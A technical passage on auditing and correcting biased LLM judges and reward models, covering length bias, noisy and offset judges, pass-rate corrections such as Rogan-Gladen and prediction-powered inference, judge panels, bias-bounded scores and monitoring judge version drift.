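Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the new tests. Twelve others showed that a model's responses improved after the correction, but didn't report changes in enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the true quality of such responses. Some of the corrections in these last 25 works may still have worked as intended.

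The paper recommends testing a correction with at least two starting models of different lineages, through best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run. Evaluators should report correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They should also report how much the correction changed the size of the rewards, because a correction that only shrinks all the rewards would make training change the model less, which could be mistaken for removing a bias.

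### Costs and limits

Testing what a reward model selects takes much less compute than testing what it trains. With 200 prompts, two models and 64 responses per prompt, a selection test requires generating and scoring 25,600 responses. A simple script can count words, but a language model may have to rate confidence or flattery. Its ratings can share the reward model's biases, so people should check a sample of them.

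The length-penalty experiment took 12 training runs on a model with only three billion parameters, and repeating it with a second starting model would take 12 more. Using one seed per setting saves money, but an auditor then can't tell an effect of the correction from ordinary variation between runs. It makes sense to run the selection test first and train only with reward models that pass it.

Measuring correctness still requires labels. If the tasks have answer keys, a program can check all 25,600 responses. For open-ended tasks, an auditor can draw one random set of responses for each $n$ and label only the one the evaluator selects. With five values of $n$, that is at most 2,000 labels for the two models, or 200 per model at each $n$, which is enough to reveal large changes in quality but not small ones. Comparing selected responses with other correct ones requires further labels.

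Those labels must come from a more careful source than the reward model's training data. Otherwise they may share the reward model's bias, and padding will look like quality at every $n$.

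## Diagnosing an evaluator and deciding what to do with it

Suppose a team audits four judges that score responses from one to ten. A judge's choice in a pair is the response it scores higher. Each judge scores 200 pairs in which the better response is longer and 200 in which it is shorter. In another 200 pairs, the team pads one randomly chosen response and counts the verdicts that change. The team also compares the judges' scores with reference scores.

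| Judge | Verdicts changed on repeat | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter | Changed towards padded answer | Changed away from it | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 88% | 87% | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 22% | 76% | 75% | 31 | 29 | 0 |
| C | 2% | 95% | 67% | 41 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4% | 88% | 87% | 9 | 8 | −1.5 |

Judge B is noisy. It often changes its verdict when a comparison is repeated, but it is about equally accurate in both groups, and padding moved verdicts in both directions. The noise could still hide a small bias, since padding raised the padded answers' win rate by 1 point, with a 95% interval of about −7 to 9 points.

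Judge C favours longer answers. It is the most repeatable of the four judges, and its overall accuracy is 81%, against 75.5% for B, so a team that looked only at repeatability and overall accuracy would prefer C to B. But C is 28 points less accurate when the better answer is shorter. McNemar's test on the padded pairs gives a statistic of $38^2/44$, or 32.8, and chance would produce a value this large about once in 100 million tests. C would score higher than A on an audit set where the better answer was longer in more than about three-quarters of the pairs.

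Judge D is harsh, but it prefers the same response as A in every pair, so no test on pairs can tell them apart. Its harshness shows only when its scores are compared with reference scores.

Judge A passes, but these tests could miss a modest bias. The 95% interval for the one-point gap between its two accuracies runs from about −5 to 7 points, and the team tested only one feature, length.

### Matching the response to the fault

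| Fault | First response | When that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Average repeated calls | Majority votes are no more accurate than single calls |
| Errors that follow a feature | Correct by group, or restrict use | The bias returns on fresh edited pairs |
| Constant offset | Shift the scale | The offset differs between weak and strong responses |
| Verdicts that carry almost no information | Replace the judge | |

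Whether majority votes help B depends on how its noise is spread across pairs. If B is equally noisy on every pair, it gives its usual verdict 87.4% of the time, because two runs would then disagree on 2 × 0.874 × 0.126 = 22% of pairs. A majority of three calls would raise its accuracy from 75.5% to about 81%, and a majority of five to 83%, approaching 84% with more calls. But B would also change 22% of its verdicts if it chose at random on 44% of pairs and always gave the same verdict on the rest. In that case, majority votes would not improve its accuracy. To find out whether they help, the team can run B several times on the pairs the team has already labelled. If they do, it should repeat the padding test using majority votes, because less noise makes a small bias easier to see.

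Repeated calls won't help C. The team could fit a length penalty on half of the labelled pairs, subtract it from C's scores and test the result on the other half. Since a correction can move a bias to another feature, the team should also check the responses that the corrected judge selects. A simpler option is to accept C's verdict only when it picks the shorter answer and send the remaining pairs to a person or another judge. C picks the shorter answer in 144 of the 400 labelled pairs and is right in 134 of them (93%), but it is right in only 74% of the 256 pairs where it picks the longer one. These percentages hold only for a similar mix of pairs.

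With judge A available, replacing C makes more sense than repairing it, especially if the team will train a model on the scores.

Adding 1.5 points to D's scores fixes its fault. Without the shift, a response that deserves a 7 gets 5.5 and fails a pass mark of 6. If D's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 responses with reference scores are enough to estimate the offset to within about 0.3 points. If the offset is larger for strong responses than for weak ones, the team needs to fit a line instead of adding a constant. D needs no correction for choosing between two responses, provided it scores both.

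### Correcting a pass rate

Of the two judges with 85% accuracy, judge 1 fails 15% of good responses and passes 15% of bad ones, while judge 2 fails 2% of good responses and passes 28% of bad ones. If 90% of a system's responses are good, judge 1's pass rate for the system is 78% ($0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15$) and judge 2's is 91% ($0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.28$).

Judge 1's pass rate is 12 points too low because the judge has the same error rate on good and bad responses, and there are nine times as many good ones. Purely random errors would have the same effect. Noise in a score can go up or down, but an error on a good response can only turn a pass into a fail, so the errors don't average to zero. Judging more responses leaves the rate at 78%. Repeating each judgement helps if the errors vary between calls, and taking the majority of five independent calls would raise the rate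 to 88%.

Judge 2's two kinds of error almost cancel at that pass rate. If only half of the responses were good, judge 2 would pass 63% of them all and judge 1 would pass exactly 50%.

The Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and came from disease screening, reverses this distortion. Let $\hat p$ be the reported pass rate, $a$ the false-accept rate and $r$ the false-reject rate. The corrected rate is

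$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - a}{1 - a - r}$$

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.7 for both judges. The formula gives $(0.78 - 0.15)/0.7 = 90\%$ for judge 1 and $(0.91 - 0.28)/0.7 = 90\%$ for judge 2.

In practice the team has to estimate the two error rates from labelled responses, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

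for $n$ judged responses, $m_0$ labelled bad responses and $m_1$ labelled good ones. With 1,000 judged responses and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the margin of error is about 10 points for judge 1 and 5 for judge 2. The judges have the same J, but at a pass rate of 90% the false-reject rate matters most, and judge 2's is low and therefore easier to estimate precisely. Judge 1's uncorrected 78% would have a margin of only 2.6 points, around the wrong value.

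Adjusting the ratio of bad to good responses in the labelled set can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues recommend about $(1/\hat p - 1)\sqrt{a/r}$ labelled bad responses for each good one. For judge 1 that means 44 bad and 156 good instead of 100 of each, which reduces the margin from 10 points to 8. To do this, the team needs responses whose quality it can roughly predict before labelling.

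When Lee and colleagues corrected GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on votes from Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from the labelled responses to the new ones. A length-biased judge can break this assumption. Suppose it has these rates:

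| | Good responses passed | Bad responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 95% | 35% |
| Short responses | 85% | 5% |
| Labelled set, half long | 90% | 20% |

A new system writes long responses 90% of the time, and 60% of the responses at each length are good. The judge passes 71% of the long responses and 53% of the short ones, or 69.2% overall. Correcting with the pooled rates gives $(0.692 - 0.20)/0.70$, or about 70%, which is ten points too high. In their conference poster, Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates within each group, correcting each group and then averaging. Here that gives $(0.71 - 0.35)/0.60$ for long responses and $(0.53 - 0.05)/0.80$ for short ones. Both equal the true rate of 60%, so their average does too. This method needs enough labels in each group to estimate that group's error rates.

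### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average without estimating the two error rates. People label a random sample of the responses under test, and the judge scores all of them. The average difference between judge and people in the sample is then subtracted from the judge's overall average:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

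Here $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict on labelled response $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human verdict. Suppose judge 1 passes 78% of all responses. If it also passes 78% of the labelled sample, and people pass 90% of that sample, the estimate is 78 + 12, or 90%. The method also works with numerical scores, so it would correct D's average. It would correct a length-biased judge's average too, because a random sample contains that judge's errors in about the same proportion as the full set.

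A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how far to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original method, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge and reports the human average $\bar Y$. Users pick the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled responses are a random sample of those under test. The table applies the paper's formulas to the two judges and gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points, assuming 200 random labels, a true pass rate of 90% and unlimited judge calls.

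| Method | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| PPI++ | 3.6 | 2.8 |

For judge 1, Rogan-Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the direct evidence that people passed 90% of the sample. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal error rates, their method can beat human labels alone only if J exceeds about 0.71, which judge 1 just misses. With a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response, the method beats human labels alone only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for beating human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

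Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled set has a different share of good responses from the set being evaluated. Suppose half the labelled responses are good, as is often the case in audit sets. Judge 1 and people both pass 50% of them, so the average difference is zero and prediction-powered inference leaves Judge 1's 78% pass rate uncorrected. Rogan-Gladen still returns 90%, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. PPI++ is the better choice for a fresh random sample, and Rogan-Gladen for an older labelled set with a different mix.

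When labels are very scarce, a team can accept a little bias in exchange for less variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, but keeps each error rate within a range that the labels support. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% relative to other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that allows different error rates at different levels of judge confidence cut it by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative. Even that is a modest gain, because a 30% cut in squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller.

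These methods correct an average but don't change the individual scores, so they can't help with best-of-n selection or training, which use those scores.

### Sharing a correction between models

Labelling is expensive, so a team comparing two systems may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make the comparison badly wrong. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3's true lead in accuracy was 4.8 points, and the table gives each estimate of that lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

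| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The uncorrected comparison already ranked the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction made the error larger, with high apparent confidence. With the same error rates for both models, the false-accept rate cancels and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign, but it enlarges any error. The raw gaps are 0.38 and 0.53 times the corrected ones, which matches the two judges' J values on Qwen's answers.

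On Gemma 3's answers, J was only 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B. Separate corrections divide by these small numbers, so their intervals are too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right sign but overestimated the lead, putting it at about three times its true size. Its estimate depends mainly on the human labels when the judge provides so little information, and Gemma 3's lead was probably larger in the labelled sample than in the test set.

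Fiedler proposes two diagnostics to run before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is J for each model under test, with a confidence interval, because corrections become unstable when J is low. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing error rates between them. In the biology test, both judges clearly failed this check, with ΔJ values of −0.29 and −0.35.

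A ΔJ interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the intervals included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. The error rates can differ even when ΔJ is exactly zero. Suppose a judge treats one model's responses as judge 1 would and another's as judge 2 would, so J is 0.7 for both. If both models are right 90% of the time, applying judge 1's error rates to both gives 90% for the first and an impossible 109% for the second. A team should therefore compare the false-accept and false-reject rates as well as J.

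Fiedler also recommends that reports state which correction they used, whether the models shared labels, how many labels there were, and what sources of randomness the intervals cover. If the diagnostics look bad, the report should make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

### Calibrating every judge or dropping the worst

With a panel of judges and some labels, a team can drop the weakest judges or keep them all and learn how far to trust each one. Dropping judge C would discard useful evidence, because when C picks the shorter answer it is right 93% of the time, compared with 88% for judge A. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once the team knows to reverse its verdicts.

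*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Yanran Li, 2026) tests this on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges. It combines each panel's verdicts into one probability that a given answer is better, then recalibrates that probability using labelled pairs. It compares the full panel with the three, five or ten most accurate judges on log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better.

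| Benchmark | All judges | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar (instruction-following) | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel also beat the top three judges on every benchmark, and beat the top ten on all but LLMBar, where the panel included two judges that did worse than chance. Before recalibration, however, dropping judges made the verdicts more accurate. On JudgeBench, the top three were right on 80.3% of pairs and the full panel on 73.9%.

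Those two sets of results are hard to reconcile. A wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total log loss, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong. Yet the full panel was wrong on 26% of JudgeBench pairs before recalibration, which normally rescales the combined probability without changing the order of the pairs. Recalibration may have learned the position of the correct answer, if the data nearly always recorded it in the same position. Without an explanation for the jump in accuracy, the table is weak evidence for keeping every judge.

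The theoretical argument is sounder. An ideal predictor can't do worse by seeing more verdicts, because it can ignore the useless ones. But a real team has to learn each judge's reliability from limited labels, and judges that share errors, like those in Kohli's panel, add less information than the same number of independent judges would. Li also advises filtering out judges whose verdicts are readable less than 90% of the time and judges that are reliably worse than chance.

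A team that needs probabilities and has a few hundred labels could fit both versions on half the labels and compare log loss on the other half. The model should also include the features that bias a judge. Without length as an input, for example, the model can't learn that C is more reliable when C picks the shorter answer. If the team has no labels, or will take a simple majority vote, it is better to leave out a judge like C.

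### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Some teams want a guarantee without collecting labels. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer one that limits how much a judge's scores can move under irrelevant edits. They take a fixed batch of responses, $D$, and make a random harmless edit to get a second version, $D'$. The edit might reformat a response, for example. If $M$ is the process that produces the published scores, the guarantee is

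$$P\big(\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big) \le \delta$$

The two sets of scores differ by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. The method measures how far the edits typically move the scores, shrinks all the scores towards a central value, and adds random noise.

The guarantee limits how much edits can change the judge's scores but not how wrong those scores are, so a judge that gave every response the same score would satisfy it. It also covers only this batch and the kinds of edit the team measured, plus any unknown bias whose effect is no larger.

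The method limits bias mainly by shrinking the differences between responses' scores. Feuer and colleagues describe the added noise as mitigating bias, but their theorem sets only a maximum on the noise, so any smaller amount also satisfies it. The typical change in scores after an edit, $\Delta$, has to be less than $\tau\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With their settings of $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.035 points. If edits typically move the scores by half a point, the method has to shrink the score differences to about 7% of their original size.

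Shrinking keeps the scores in order, so judge C would still rank padded answers too high, though by a smaller margin. In tests with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. Feuer and colleagues present this as evidence that the method preserves useful information. But the method would also preserve a bias in the original ranking, and a correction that removed a large bias should change the ranking.

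The method is therefore more useful for reporting scores than for fixing the judge. Readers can use it to see which score differences are too small to trust, given how sensitive the judge is to edits. A team that needs C to stop favouring long answers still has to correct C's scores or replace C.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes one judge, with one prompt, on one kind of response. Changing any of these requires another audit, but not always new labels.

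**A new judge version.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on the same machine-learning research proposals. The results below come from 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Change of version | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Tied pairs | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
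| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (not significant) | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 86% | 59% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one and could list their defects, so someone who read only its explanations might not have noticed that the scores barely varied. Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would change 70% of the selection on average, so a change of 59% isn't far from what random choice would produce.

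Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change in a judge's scores. If the scores have moved up or down but kept their order, the team can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, the team has to rescore the old items with the new judge, because rescaling the old scores can't recover the new order. If the judge has stopped distinguishing between items, the team should withhold it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of clean, flawed and ordinary items are enough to tell these cases apart. Their thresholds gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of commercial judges, but they set those thresholds after seeing some of the main data.

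More than a third of the items in Qwen's top 30% changed, although the Qwen change is treated as mainly a shift in average. Ordinary noise between runs accounts for some of this turnover. A team that uses scores to choose between items should probably rescore them after any version change, even if the average is easy to correct.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new Mistral judge's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 but had no effect on the old version. A prompt that worked with one version may therefore need another audit with the next. The type of material also matters, since the new version still distinguished between items when it reviewed code.

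A commercial provider may change its judge without telling anyone, so when the average score moves, the team can't tell whether the judge or the system under test has changed. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, solves this with a fixed set of human-labelled responses that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the system can't affect these responses, so a shift in their scores points to the judge.

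Checking for a shift after every new score creates a multiple-testing problem. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated this way on a rolling window, raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs where nothing had changed. Li's monitor instead works like a series of bets that the judge has shifted. It starts with one unit and stakes part of its current total on each rescoring. If the judge hasn't changed, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often the team checks. Monitoring several criteria in both directions requires a higher threshold.

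The monitor detected a real change from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. After a change to a stricter prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The errors arose because the stricter prompt also lowered the system's scores, and the alarm for the system sometimes went off well before the one for the judge. Rescoring the labelled responses more often reduces that risk but costs more.

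The fixed responses can't show whether the judge makes different errors on a new model's answers. If the new model writes longer answers and the judge's error rates differ on them, the scores on the old responses stay the same. The monitor would then report a change in the system even if the new model's answers were no better or worse. Only labels on the new model's own responses can separate a change in quality from a change in the judge's error rates.

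Auditing a new judge or prompt takes less new labelling than auditing a new model under test, because the team can run the judge or prompt on responses that people have already labelled. For a new model, if the judge accepts 15 of 100 responses that people labelled bad, the 95% interval for its false-accept rate is about 9% to 23%. That is precise enough to detect a judge that has become much more lenient, but not to support a claim that one model is two points better than another.
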